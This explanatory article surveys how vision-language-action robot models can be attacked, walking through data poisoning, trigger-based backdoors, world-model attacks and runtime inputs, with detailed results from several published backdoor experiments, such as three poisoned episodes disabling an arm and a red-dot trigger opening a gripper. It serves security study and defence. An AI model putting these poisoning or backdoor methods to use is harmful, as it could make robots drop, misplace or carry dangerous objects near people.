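# Attack surfaces of robot foundation models: poisoned training data and runtime inputs

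## Robot foundation models and the two times an attacker can act

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as web images, text and recordings of many robots, and then adapt to control particular machines. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images, a plain-language instruction and the robot's joint positions into movements. Early industrial robots repeat trajectories that an engineer programmed. The next generation computes its paths from explicit mathematical models of the arm and its surroundings. In *SoK*, a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of these machines, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat robots with foundation models as a third generation, able to act on an open-ended request in an unfamiliar room.

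Robot foundation models get their flexibility from learning, which gives an attacker two chances to interfere. Before deployment, the attacker can poison the training data by altering the examples the model learns from. Once the robot is at work, the attacker can carry out a runtime attack by altering what the model receives through its cameras or instructions, or by changing the model's commands on their way to the motors.

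The leading models change from month to month. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable VLA. A day earlier, NVIDIA had announced GR00T 2. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes it as an open "world action model", which predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model of the same type, in August, after pretraining it on more than a million hours of first-person video of people. Physical Intelligence published its model π0.7 in April and opened a test version of a hosted service in October. But most published attacks use older models whose weights anyone can download, mainly OpenVLA from 2024 and Physical Intelligence's π0. The results apply to the newest systems only to the extent that those systems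 share the older models' design.

### One control step

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current vision-language-action model (VLA) with about five billion parameters. Most of them are in a backbone that began as Gemma 3, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text. Another 860 million are in the action expert, a smaller network that produces the movements.

At time t, the model receives an observation, o_t, made up of the current joint positions and images from up to four cameras. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart, and a context, C_t. The context contains the task ("clean the kitchen"), the current subtask ("open the fridge door"), labels for the desired speed and quality, and sometimes a generated image of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

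The model uses all this to output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement, but the robot carries out only 15 or 25 steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before it switches to a newer chunk. During that time the arm follows a plan based on old images.

Gong and colleagues use two functions to describe how the chunk becomes movement. A control module turns the action a_t and the robot's physical state x_t into motor commands, c_t = K(a_t, x_t), and the hardware executes them, x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t). In π0.7, the control module is a simple feedback controller that drives each joint towards its target. When the model outputs a position for the gripper, software first calculates the joint angles that would put it there. The wrist cameras move with the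 arm, and the next images show the result.

Errors can compound in this loop because a small error at one step changes the next observation, and through it the next action, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. The loop can also hinder an attacker, since a model that gets fresh images two or three times a second may recover from one bad chunk. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

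Some of π0.7's inputs come from other models. One network generates the subtask text from the camera images, and an image generator produces the target picture from the same images and the subtask. A doctored camera view can therefore, in principle, reach the VLA both directly and through the subtask text and target picture. Because stored frames are also inputs, an altered view can continue to reach the VLA for several seconds after the camera has stopped capturing it.

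VLAs also differ in the form of their output. OpenVLA divides the range of each dimension of movement into 256 bins and outputs a bin number as a discrete token, much as a language model outputs a piece of a word. π0.7's action expert outputs continuous values. It starts from random noise and turns the noise into a chunk of movements in five refinement steps, a method known as flow matching. (The two forms can meet in one model: during training, π0.7's backbone learns to predict action tokens while the action expert learns continuous movements.)

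When a model outputs movements as tokens, an attacker can pick a bin and try to raise its probability, so methods developed against image classifiers carry over with little change. Continuous output has no bins, so the attacker has to choose a measure of distance between the movement the model outputs and the one the attacker wants, then try to reduce that distance.

### Learning by imitation

The model learns which actions to put in a chunk mostly by copying recorded examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a common way to collect them, called teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task with a set of controls while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. Each recording is called a demonstration, or episode. During training, the model predicts the next actions from the recorded images and joint positions, and the training program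 adjusts the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the recording. Engineers call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning.

With D for the set of demonstrations, θ for the weights and H for the length of a chunk, the imitation loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

π_θ(…) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded action chunk, given the context and the observations from time t−T to t. E_D is the average over the data. Training lowers L, which raises the probability of whatever actions the recordings contain. A program can compute this probability exactly for token outputs. Ai and colleagues note that flow matching optimises an approximate bound on it.

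L treats the recorded action as correct by definition, without measuring whether it is safe or follows the instruction. Anyone who can alter the recordings can therefore change what the model learns to do. Labels create a similar risk. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy episodes as well as good ones, with human annotators scoring quality from 1 to 5 and marking mistakes. In use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Someone who relabelled failures as perfect performances could in principle damage the model without changing any recorded movements.

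Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining on a large, mixed collection of data produces general weights, and fine-tuning then adjusts those weights on a smaller set for one robot or task. This second set can be very small. The developers of NEO-VLA, a two-billion-parameter model from November 2026, used 50 demonstrations for each of three real-world tasks, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). Docca reports that GR00T 2 reached 71% average success across 50 tasks with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five. With only five demonstrations, a single bad one makes up a fifth of the data for that task.

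### What the attacker changes

Let θ₀ be the weights from which a round of training starts. Everything before deployment, and every control step after it, then fits on one line:

$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D;\, \theta_0), \qquad a_{t:t+H} \sim \pi_\theta\left(\cdot \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)$$

In data poisoning, the attacker replaces the training set D with an altered set D̃. The developer follows the normal procedure and gets θ̃ = Train(D̃; θ₀) instead of θ. Poison in the pretraining data reaches a fine-tuned robot through the initial weights θ₀, if its effect survives the later training. In checkpoint tampering, the attacker alters the weights more directly, either by controlling the training procedure or by editing a checkpoint, the saved file of weights that other people download.

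A runtime attack leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged. The attacker replaces the observation o with õ, the context C with C̃, or the action chunk a with ã after the model outputs it and before the motors receive their commands.

Poisoned weights carry the misbehaviour to every robot that runs them, while a runtime attacker has to reach each robot or something that supplies its inputs. Backdoors involve both training and runtime. The attacker arranges the training so that the poisoned weights θ̃ behave like the clean weights θ on ordinary inputs but differently when a trigger appears. Somebody then has to supply the trigger while the robot operates. A sticker on a table might be such a trigger, or it might be an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a model err. Testing the sticker on a clean model would usually show which it is, since only the patch should work there. Because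 a trigger needs poisoned weights, Liu and colleagues classify backdoors under training and supply chain, even when the trigger arrives through a camera.

Both lines of research began with image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. These altered pictures, now called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks as well. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg presented BadNets, neural networks with planted backdoors. One was a street-sign classifier that performed normally until a small sticker on a stop sign made it report a speed limit. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists an early attack on a robot, in which Melis and colleagues (2017) targeted the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot, by changing pixels in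 only one region of the image.

The iCub attack assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and use them to calculate which small changes to an image will push the output furthest in a chosen direction. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and watch outputs, so they must use trial and error or compute the attack on a similar open model and hope that it transfers, as Szegedy's altered pictures often did. Liu and colleagues also distinguish a grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture or part of the robot's state, and a system-level attacker, who can reach the network or the robot's internal messages. Whatever their access to the model or system, an attacker using a printed patch must also be able to get it in front of the camera.

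Liu and colleagues count access to training data among the powers of a white-box attacker, but in practice a black-box attacker can have it too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their own data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it through a hosted gateway. These customers can query the model without holding its weights, yet they supply the data that shapes those weights. Someone who slipped an altered episode into the upload would be a black-box attacker able to change D. The service also sends images out and action chunks back over a network, so anyone who can break into that connection can reach a and ã.

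### What counts as success

Researchers first test most of these attacks in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Attack papers generally use four groups of ten tasks. One group varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, while the fourth has longer tasks with several stages. An episode counts as a success if the objects end up in the required arrangement, even if the arm hits something along the way, so LIBERO scores are a poor guide to physical danger.

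The clean success rate is the share of tasks that the robot completes with no attack present. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks (80%) at least once without any demonstrations for them, and averaged 71% success with one demonstration each. These figures do not show that a demonstration made the robot worse, because completing a task once in several attempts is much easier than completing it in most of them.

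Attack success rates, the share of trials in which an attack has its effect, are hard to compare across papers because authors choose which effect to count. Suppose a robot under attack fails 80 of 100 trials, and in five of those failures it moves to the spot the attacker chose. The success rate is 80% if the paper counts failed tasks, but 5% if it counts only trials that achieve the attacker's goal. Some authors instead report how far the attack shifts the model's predicted actions on stored images. Because no robot acts on those predictions, this measurement doesn't show whether the error would grow or fade as the robot moved.

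Counting failures can also overstate an attack's effect, because robots sometimes fail without one. DoNews gives NEO-VLA's average success rate on LIBERO as 95.3%, so an attack that did nothing would still be credited with failures in nearly 5% of trials. On LIBERO-Plus, a version with disturbances such as moved cameras and image noise, the model's weighted score is 89.7%. A fair test of a patch therefore needs to compare it with a harmless picture of the same size in the same place, as well as with the undisturbed scene.

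Researchers usually count a language attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse a harmful request. Liu and colleagues argue that this systematically overstates the physical risk, because the model must accept the request, the resulting plan must serve the attacker's aim, and the robot must be able to carry it out. Many attacks that work on the text fail at the last stage because the arm cannot reach the object, a collision limit stops it, or the robot has no skill that matches the plan.

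## Where robot training data comes from and who can alter it

The training set D in the equations above usually combines collections with very different contributors. A robot model may learn about objects and words from web pages, how people handle things from videos of them working, and how to move from recordings of robots. To poison D, an attacker must be able to write to at least one of these collections, and which one determines what the attacker can change. Someone who uploads a video controls little more than its pixels, while someone who records a robot demonstration also controls the actions the model learns to copy.

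| Layer | Who can add to it | Images | Text | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images and text | Anyone who controls a page that a crawler reads | Yes | Yes | None present |
| First-person human video | App users, factory staff, subcontractors | Yes | Often only the choice of task | Software infers them |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | Operators and data vendors | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Pooled academic sets | Contributing laboratories, and whoever converts the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
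| Community uploads | Any account holder | Yes | Yes, unless the developer rewrites it | Yes |
| Generated data | Whoever supplies the starting frames, the generator or the simulator | Indirectly | The developer writes the prompt | Software infers or simulates them |

### Web images and text

Most VLAs, including π0.7, start from a vision-language model already trained on web pages. A developer who downloads such a model gets the weights but not the training data, so can't search the data for poison. An attacker who gets a page into that data controls pictures and words but no robot actions. The poison might change how the model recognises an object or reads a phrase, if its effect survives the later robot training.

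In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an outsider could alter such data. The publishers of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, distributed it as a list of web addresses and captions, and users downloaded the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone who bought one of those domains could replace the harmless pictures the curators had seen with new ones for everyone who downloaded the set afterwards. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 pictures. They also described an attack on datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in the dataset even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

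Hugging Face, the largest of the hubs that now distribute robot data, stores the files themselves and keeps earlier versions, so a developer can settle on one version and get the same files every time. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an openly licensed collection of first-person work video that its maintainer, Hub Labs, releases on Hugging Face in numbered versions, with a target of 100,000 hours. Expired domains matter much less for data like this, but hubs and apps also let strangers contribute data directly, so an attacker no longer needs to buy a domain.

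### Video of people at work

First-person video is one of the fastest-growing kinds of robot training data, and companies get much of it from strangers. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, runs an app called Index that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or stocking shelves. Figure's *Introducing Index* (August 2026) reports 16 million videos and 264,000 downloads across 108 countries after four months. Later press reports give higher figures, which also come from the company. According to 东方财富网's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026), Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, gave a total of 37.5 million clips at a staff meeting that the company put on YouTube in October. Uploads had risen from 30 minutes of video per second to about 81, or some 116,600 hours a day. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, reports 1.26 million downloads and 112 countries. The video totals count uploads, presumably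 including clips that Figure later discards.

The Chinese retailer JD.com has set a target of similar size. It announced in *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026) that its cloud business would collect more than 10 million hours of training data over two years. According to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*, the plan in the spring was for over 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders to film their work, and for robots to supply another million hours. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, recorded over a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial.

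易 reports that average task progress for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 on a 72-task test rose from 50% to 70% as developers increased the human video in its training from none to more than 400,000 hours. Because this video can influence robot behaviour that much, it is a worthwhile target for attackers.

Figure lets anyone sign up to contribute training data. 易 describes a garment factory where workers wear head cameras for an extra 10 yuan an hour, and many of them don't know or much care where the video goes. Orders for such footage can pass from the developer through several layers of subcontractors, any of whom could in principle swap or edit the files.

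Index processes uploads in five stages. Automated filters check technical, visual and semantic quality, and then human analysts audit samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to evade the filters. Software discards clips that closely resemble accepted ones and rebalances the rest by task. Finally, Figure generates the captions itself. An attacker can therefore stage a scene and choose the task it belongs to, but has little control over the caption's wording. Removing near-duplicates should also hinder an attacker who submits the same staged clip hundreds of times, but not one who places the same object in hundreds of different kitchens.

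Human video contains no robot actions. A film of somebody folding a shirt has only frames, v, from which software g must estimate a substitute action â. In simplified form, the training loss for such video is

$$\hat a_t = g(v)_t, \qquad L_{\text{video}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\log \pi_\theta(\hat a_t \mid v_t)\right]$$

where w_t is the weight that the developer gives to each estimate. Some developers reconstruct the path of the hand and wrist and map it onto a robot. Others train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at successive frames and infers what action must have come between them. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) calls the results "noisy pseudo-actions", because tracking jitters and hands disappear behind objects. Its developers learn only from the position estimates they consider highly reliable, and lower w_t where the estimate looks poor.

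The uploader chooses v, but not g or w_t. To teach a robot a particular movement, an attacker would have to perform it clearly enough for the software to recover it, and the movement would still have to work when transferred from a human hand to a gripper. Altered pixels might instead cause g to estimate the wrong movement, but the attacker usually doesn't know which g the developer will use, and a strange estimate may get a low weight. Some recording devices would give an attacker more control. *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026) contrasts Index, which mainly collects video, with the Chinese data company Mifeng, whose wearable devices also record position to the millimetre, touch and force. Anyone who could falsify those readings would be much closer to writing the action labels directly.

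Nobody appears to have published a test of poisoning a robot model through first-person human video. The closest experiment, *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), poisoned VaViM, a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video, and measured the effect on VaVAM, a separate module that plans the car's path from VaViM's internal predictions. Each training example had four context frames followed by four future frames. In 5% of the examples, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the context frames but left the future frames unchanged, so the rider seemed to vanish. They trained VaVAM only on unaltered driving records.

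When the rider was in every context frame, the poisoned VaViM left him out of all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data. In 86.2% of tests, the rider vanished from the predictions and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 12.5% for the clean model. Both failures also occurred in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle, so the backdoor was only partly specific to its trigger.

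Altered pixels can evidently change planned movement even when every action label is clean. It is much less certain how far this applies to human video. Shuai and colleagues tested one trigger on one system and did not use the resulting plans to drive a car. They also froze the poisoned model while training the planner, whereas later training on robot data could overwrite some of what a VLA learned from video.

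### Recordings of robots

A teleoperated demonstration gives an attacker the most direct control, because the operator chooses the recorded actions. The expense limits how many people get the chance. Each recording ties up a robot and its operator, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the data ends up being useful. 易 puts the price of teleoperated data at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, against 100 to 300 for data collected without a robot. The people who can write to this layer are therefore mostly employees and the staff of data vendors, along with anyone who can reach the stored files. (Some developers also train on what their deployed robots record.)

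Academic laboratories pool their recordings. Open X-Embodiment, which a large collaboration released in 2023, combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings. *Physical AI* (2026) lists it among the aggregators that gather datasets in common formats. A user of the pool has to trust the laboratory that made each recording and whoever converted the files, since a conversion script handles every image, instruction and action. OpenVLA's developers trained it on about 970,000 of these recordings, so a poisoned component dataset could affect many later models. Some large collections, such as AgiBot World with about a million recordings, are gated, which limits who can download the data but does not protect users from poisoned recordings already in it.

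Community uploads are open to far more people. LeRobot is Hugging Face's free software library for robot learning, and its users share recordings in a common format. *LeRobot* (2026) reports that more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets by September 2025. *Physical AI* puts the number of datasets in the tens of thousands as of October 2026. An uploader controls the images, the task description and the actions. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, warn that there is no guarantee contributors are honest. In their test, three poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones were enough to disable a robot arm whenever a trigger word appeared.

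Developers do filter these uploads before training on them. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes how developers chose 481 community datasets to train a small open VLA, based on robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. They also had a vision-language model write new task descriptions because the originals were inconsistent. This step would probably have removed a trigger word hidden in a description, although it wasn't designed to. It would not have removed a suspicious object from the images.

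*MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a larger selection of 1,222 datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes and about 184 hours of recording. Its developers first checked that files had the required fields and no corrupt values, then removed datasets that looked like evaluation runs or had unsuitable licences. Finally, they averaged an automated quality score, TOPReward, over the last three sampled episodes of each dataset and compared the result with the average for datasets that people had audited. The score therefore covered 3,666 episodes, fewer than one in ten of those in the corpus.

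### Generated demonstrations

Some developers generate training data with software to avoid the cost of new recordings. An ordinary simulator computes what the robot would see and do, so whoever writes its code or supplies the files describing its objects can affect every episode. A world model can instead take a starting image and a written instruction and produce a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. An inverse dynamics model then estimates the robot's actions from the video.

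*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha et al., 2026) considers a vendor who sells demonstrations that look safe and would train a safe robot if the developer used them directly. The vendor has altered the pixels very slightly so that the developer's world model responds to a harmless instruction as though it were a dangerous one. The attack requires white-box access to the world model, which is plausible because training one is so expensive that many developers will use a public one.

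The researchers tried this on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 with nine hazardous objects, such as a fork that should not go on a plate about to be microwaved. They generated 20 videos per object in each condition and judged them by eye. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, altered frames led to the dangerous action in an average of 42% of videos across the nine objects. With a familiar camera position and a specific instruction, the average was 4%, and clean frames gave about 1% or less. In the condition most favourable to the attack, results ranged from 5% for a bottle of oil to 100% for a gun. A developer could write more specific instructions, but the vendor chooses the objects and the camera angle.

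Rathbun and colleagues couldn't complete this attack on a VLA. The generated videos showed impossible grasps and objects appearing from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model failed on unfamiliar scenes. They did plant a full backdoor in a much smaller policy that learned by trial and error inside a world model. They altered 5% of its starting states so that the predicted future became incoherent unless the policy chose one particular action. The policy learned to take that action when the trigger appeared, and otherwise performed as well as one trained on clean data.

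If better generators make the VLA version of the attack work, an audit of the purchased recordings won't detect it, because the dangerous episode doesn't exist until the developer runs the world model. Auditors would also have to check the generated episodes. The researchers found that two existing kinds of automatic check, NVIDIA's own guardrail and software that compares the video with the instruction, were unreliable or useless without adaptation.

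### Tracing and checking contributions

A developer who knows who supplied each episode can cap each person's share of the data and, if some of a person's episodes prove malicious, remove the rest of them. However, an account is weak evidence of identity. In the MolmoAct2 corpus, 1% of the data is about 380 episodes, roughly what four average contributors supplied, so a per-account cap would do little to limit one person who could open four accounts. With subcontracted video, the account may belong to a firm several steps removed from the person who filmed it.

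Hashes and signatures can reveal changes made to a file after it was recorded. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel changes the code. Carlini's team recommended publishing hashes alongside web addresses so that users could reject a substituted picture. A digital signature also ties the hash to the holder of a secret key, so it would expose a subcontractor who swapped a worker's signed footage. Neither method detects an episode that was already malicious when its author signed it.

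Lineage records connect each trained model to the data behind it. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents an open-source system that stores a recording, the reviews of it, the decision to admit it and the resulting dataset as linked entries with content hashes. Before training starts, the system freezes the selected episodes in a "dataset lock", and it later links the resulting checkpoint to that lock and to the model it started from. If developers discover a malicious contributor, they can use records like these to find the checkpoints trained on that person's episodes. The records take up about 68 kibibytes per recording, or 0.09% of the raw data. If software inferred a label, the record would also have to identify that software. Adam Scraba of NVIDIA told Shao that developers need to be able to trace each annotation to the moment it describes.

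RoboLineage also uses AI models to review episodes before admission. In a test on 500 recordings, its decisions matched human experts' in 96.4% of cases, and it admitted 2.1% of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected. A vision-language model that was simply shown the video admitted 16% of them. RoboLineage's model calls cost $11.60 for 30 recordings. At that price, reviewing every episode in MolmoAct2's community corpus would cost roughly $15,000, which is affordable for a collection of that size. But the reviewers were looking for failed or unhelpful attempts at a task, and the test included no deliberate attack.

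A poisoned episode can be an excellent recording. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 simulated demonstrations with ones that served the attacker's goal. All five were successful runs. As a careful curator would, the researchers confirmed that replaying the recorded actions worked and that the images matched the actions. They were checking their own data, so they didn't test whether the episodes would get past a determined auditor. But the episodes were not clumsy, corrupt or incomplete, so a filter for those flaws should have passed them.

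A quality filter checks whether each episode shows a task done competently. A backdoor depends on a pattern across episodes, in which a certain object or phrase accompanies a certain movement, and each episode can look fine by itself. Unlike honest mistakes, attacks can also adapt to the filter, because an attacker can resubmit until something passes. Figure gives contributors real-time feedback to improve their recordings, and Mifeng pays only for footage that passes review, so an attacker can learn from either company what gets through. To find deliberate poisoning, an auditor would have to compare episodes across tasks and contributors, which is much easier with some idea of what the trigger might be.

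## How poisoned demonstrations plant hidden behaviour

A VLA learns patterns that hold across many episodes, such as moving the gripper to a cup when the instruction mentions one. Ordinary training does not distinguish these patterns from a link that an attacker has planted between a trigger and a movement.

### Why the loss rewards a trigger

Suppose the attacker's examples make up a share α of the training data. Each one contains a trigger, τ, and records the attacker's action a† in place of the right one. The imitation loss then has two parts:

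$$L(\theta) = -(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o, C, \tau)\right]$$

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, gives the loss in much the same form and describes training on it as learning the original task and the backdoor task together. The two parts of the loss hardly conflict, because the trigger marks which inputs belong to each task.

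A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give each action the same probability that it has in the data for that input. Let q be the share of clean examples that also happen to contain the trigger. If inputs with the trigger are otherwise alike, the model would choose the attacker's action with probability

$$P(a^\dagger \mid \tau) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q}$$

When q is zero, this probability is 1, however small α is. When α and q are both 1%, it falls to about a half, because clean examples now contradict the poisoned ones. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in the clean data. A rare trigger also preserves performance on ordinary inputs, since the poisoned examples have little effect on what the model learns to do when the trigger is absent.

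In real training, however, the model has to generalise from a few poisoned examples to new images and object positions, and only experiments can show how many examples that takes.

The model also has to be able to learn the attacker's actions. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of poisoned episodes for making a robot fail at five real tasks. One kind contained random movements, and the other contained the correct movements with every sign reversed, so that left became right and up became down. With random movements, the robot failed 71% of the time on average when the trigger was present, and succeeded only 75% of the time when it was absent. With reversed movements, the figures were 90% and 91%. Random movements give the model no consistent response to learn, and in this test they also damaged its normal behaviour.

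Action chunks create a similar problem because training cuts each recording into overlapping windows. A single altered step would appear in several windows among correct actions, so the model would get conflicting examples of what to do at almost the same moment. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by changing several consecutive steps after the trigger appeared.

### Three poisoned episodes on a real arm

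Bühler and Schutera disabled a robot arm with three poisoned episodes, and their experiment is a simple example of the whole process. They used an SO-101, a cheap arm with one camera overhead and another on its wrist. Its only task was to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. An operator recorded 400 clean episodes of 15 seconds each. The researchers used 320 to train smolVLA and held back the other 80 for testing.

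Each poisoned episode was a clean one with three changes. Its first camera frame repeated for the whole recording, a made-up command word preceded the instruction, and the same fixed joint position replaced every action. The model could then learn to move to that position whenever the word appeared, whatever the cameras showed. An attacker could make these changes to somebody else's episode without owning a robot.

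The researchers trained three models on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They tested each model with three prompts, each in four versions, one without the trigger word and three with it at the front, middle or end. They ran ten trials of each version, for a total of 120 per model and 360 in all. A trial succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word (30 trials) | Success with the word (90 trials) |
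|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With one poisoned episode in its training data, the model succeeded about 50% of the time without the trigger word and 6.7% with it. The unpoisoned model also did much worse when the word was present, presumably because it had not been trained on such prompts. Roughly half of the 43-point drop can therefore be explained without the poisoning.

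The rest of the fall, from 27.8% to 6.7%, is a drop from 25 successes in 90 trials to 6 in 90. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the trials alone. Chance in training could still explain part of it, because the comparison uses only one model of each kind, and two training runs on identical data can produce robots of different skill.

One episode also probably didn't teach the model the attacker's pose. Bühler and Schutera compared the joint angles each model predicted with those in the 80 held-out recordings, on a scale from 0 (the worst match in the study) to 1 (the closest). Without the trigger word, the models scored about 0.94. The one-episode model still scored 0.94 with the word, so its predictions were close to normal movements, not a fixed pose. The word seems only to have made the model less precise.

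The three-episode result is much firmer. The robot failed in all 90 trials with the word, and the score fell to 0.17 as the arm locked into a fixed position. This happened wherever the word appeared in the prompt, although every poisoned episode had it at the front. The experiment used only one trigger word, so it can't show whether another strange word would have set off the same behaviour. Thirty trials per model are also too few to establish that clean performance was untouched, because a ten-point drop could easily go unnoticed. The poisoned episodes would be easy to spot by eye, since nothing in the picture moves.

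### From a dropped object to a different task

A backdoor can stop a robot from completing its task or make it do a different one. The detector paper *TMT* (2026) compares three attacks on one LIBERO task, putting alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With the backdoor from *BadVLA* (2025), the arm moves away from both items. With DropVLA's, it approaches one of them, but its gripper opens and interrupts the task. GoBA, from *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), makes the robot pick up and carry a box with a toxic warning label instead.

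In DropVLA, the attacker makes the robot perform a chosen action at a chosen moment. Xu, Li and colleagues poisoned 0.31% of the episodes used to fine-tune OpenVLA, which would be one or two of their 432 recordings. The trigger was a red dot in the corner of the camera image, and the target action was to open the gripper. The attack succeeded, meaning the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the dot appearing, in 98.67% to 99.83% of simulated trials. Without the dot, the poisoned model kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's task success rate.

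Opening the gripper is part of many tasks, so a backdoor that triggers it can also work on tasks the attacker didn't poison. DropVLA worked in over 96% of trials on a group of LIBERO tasks that the researchers had not poisoned. The harm it could do would depend on what the robot was holding and what was underneath.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, spread the error over many steps instead. Their attack uses the fact that many VLAs output changes in position. If the backdoor adds a small error δ_i at each step, the total error after a chunk of K steps is

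$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i$$

The attack altered one episode per task, about 2% of the data, adding a red dot and a smooth sideways drift as the gripper neared its target. An error of one millimetre per step becomes five centimetres after 50 steps, enough to miss a cup. Attack success, the fraction of the model's normal success that the trigger removed, averaged 93.2% on LIBERO for VLA-Adapter, a model with half a billion parameters, and 92.7% for π0. The poisoned VLA-Adapter completed 95.3% of tasks without the dot, compared with 96.6% before poisoning, but only roughly 6.5% when the dot appeared.

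Xu, Shang and colleagues blame action chunking, because the arm gets no visual correction while it carries out a chunk. In their tests, the attack became much stronger when they moved from one-step to four-step chunks, then levelled off. This supports their explanation, but new images won't necessarily correct a poisoned model if the trigger is still in view. A robot that switched to a new chunk after 25 steps would already be 2.5 centimetres off, and the next chunk could add to the error.

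A gradual drift may be hard to recognise as an attack because the robot seems to have narrowly missed. The researchers say human evaluators can't tell the drift from normal movement, but they support this with example frames and plotted paths, and describe no test with evaluators. An abrupt, constant offset caused failure about as often, so making the drift gradual only helps with concealment. Anyone inspecting the poisoned images could still notice the red dot.

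GoBA replaces the instructed goal with one the attacker chose. Human operators recorded new demonstrations in a simulator. They kept the instruction unchanged but added a box with a toxic label to the scene, then picked it up and put it on the right side of the work surface. These recordings made up 10% of the training data. Zhou and colleagues then sorted the triggered trials into those where the arm touched nothing, those where it went for the box but didn't finish, and those where it achieved the attacker's goal.

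Averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks, the poisoned π0 achieved the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered trials and the poisoned OpenVLA in 58.4%. Both models failed the user's task in at least 97.5% of those trials in every group, so counting only failures would have made the two attacks look almost equally effective. π0's clean success rate never fell by more than 0.3 points in any group, and OpenVLA's rose in all four, by 1.3 to 5.2 points.

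Much of OpenVLA's shortfall came from poor execution. In a separate test with different trigger objects, it achieved the goal in 25.6% of trials when it had to pick up a knife, and tried but failed in another 59.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at attention maps, which show how strongly a network links a word in the instruction to each part of the image. In clean OpenVLA, a packet of cookies beside the soup did not draw attention away from the soup. In the poisoned model, attention for the word "soup" moved to the cookies. When the arm dropped the packet, attention stayed on it and the arm tried again. In a trial where the attack failed, attention was split between the soup and the cookies, then faded from the cookies as the gripper moved towards the soup. Attention maps are only a rough guide to what a network computes, but these are consistent with the model having learned to treat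 the trigger as the object to pick up.

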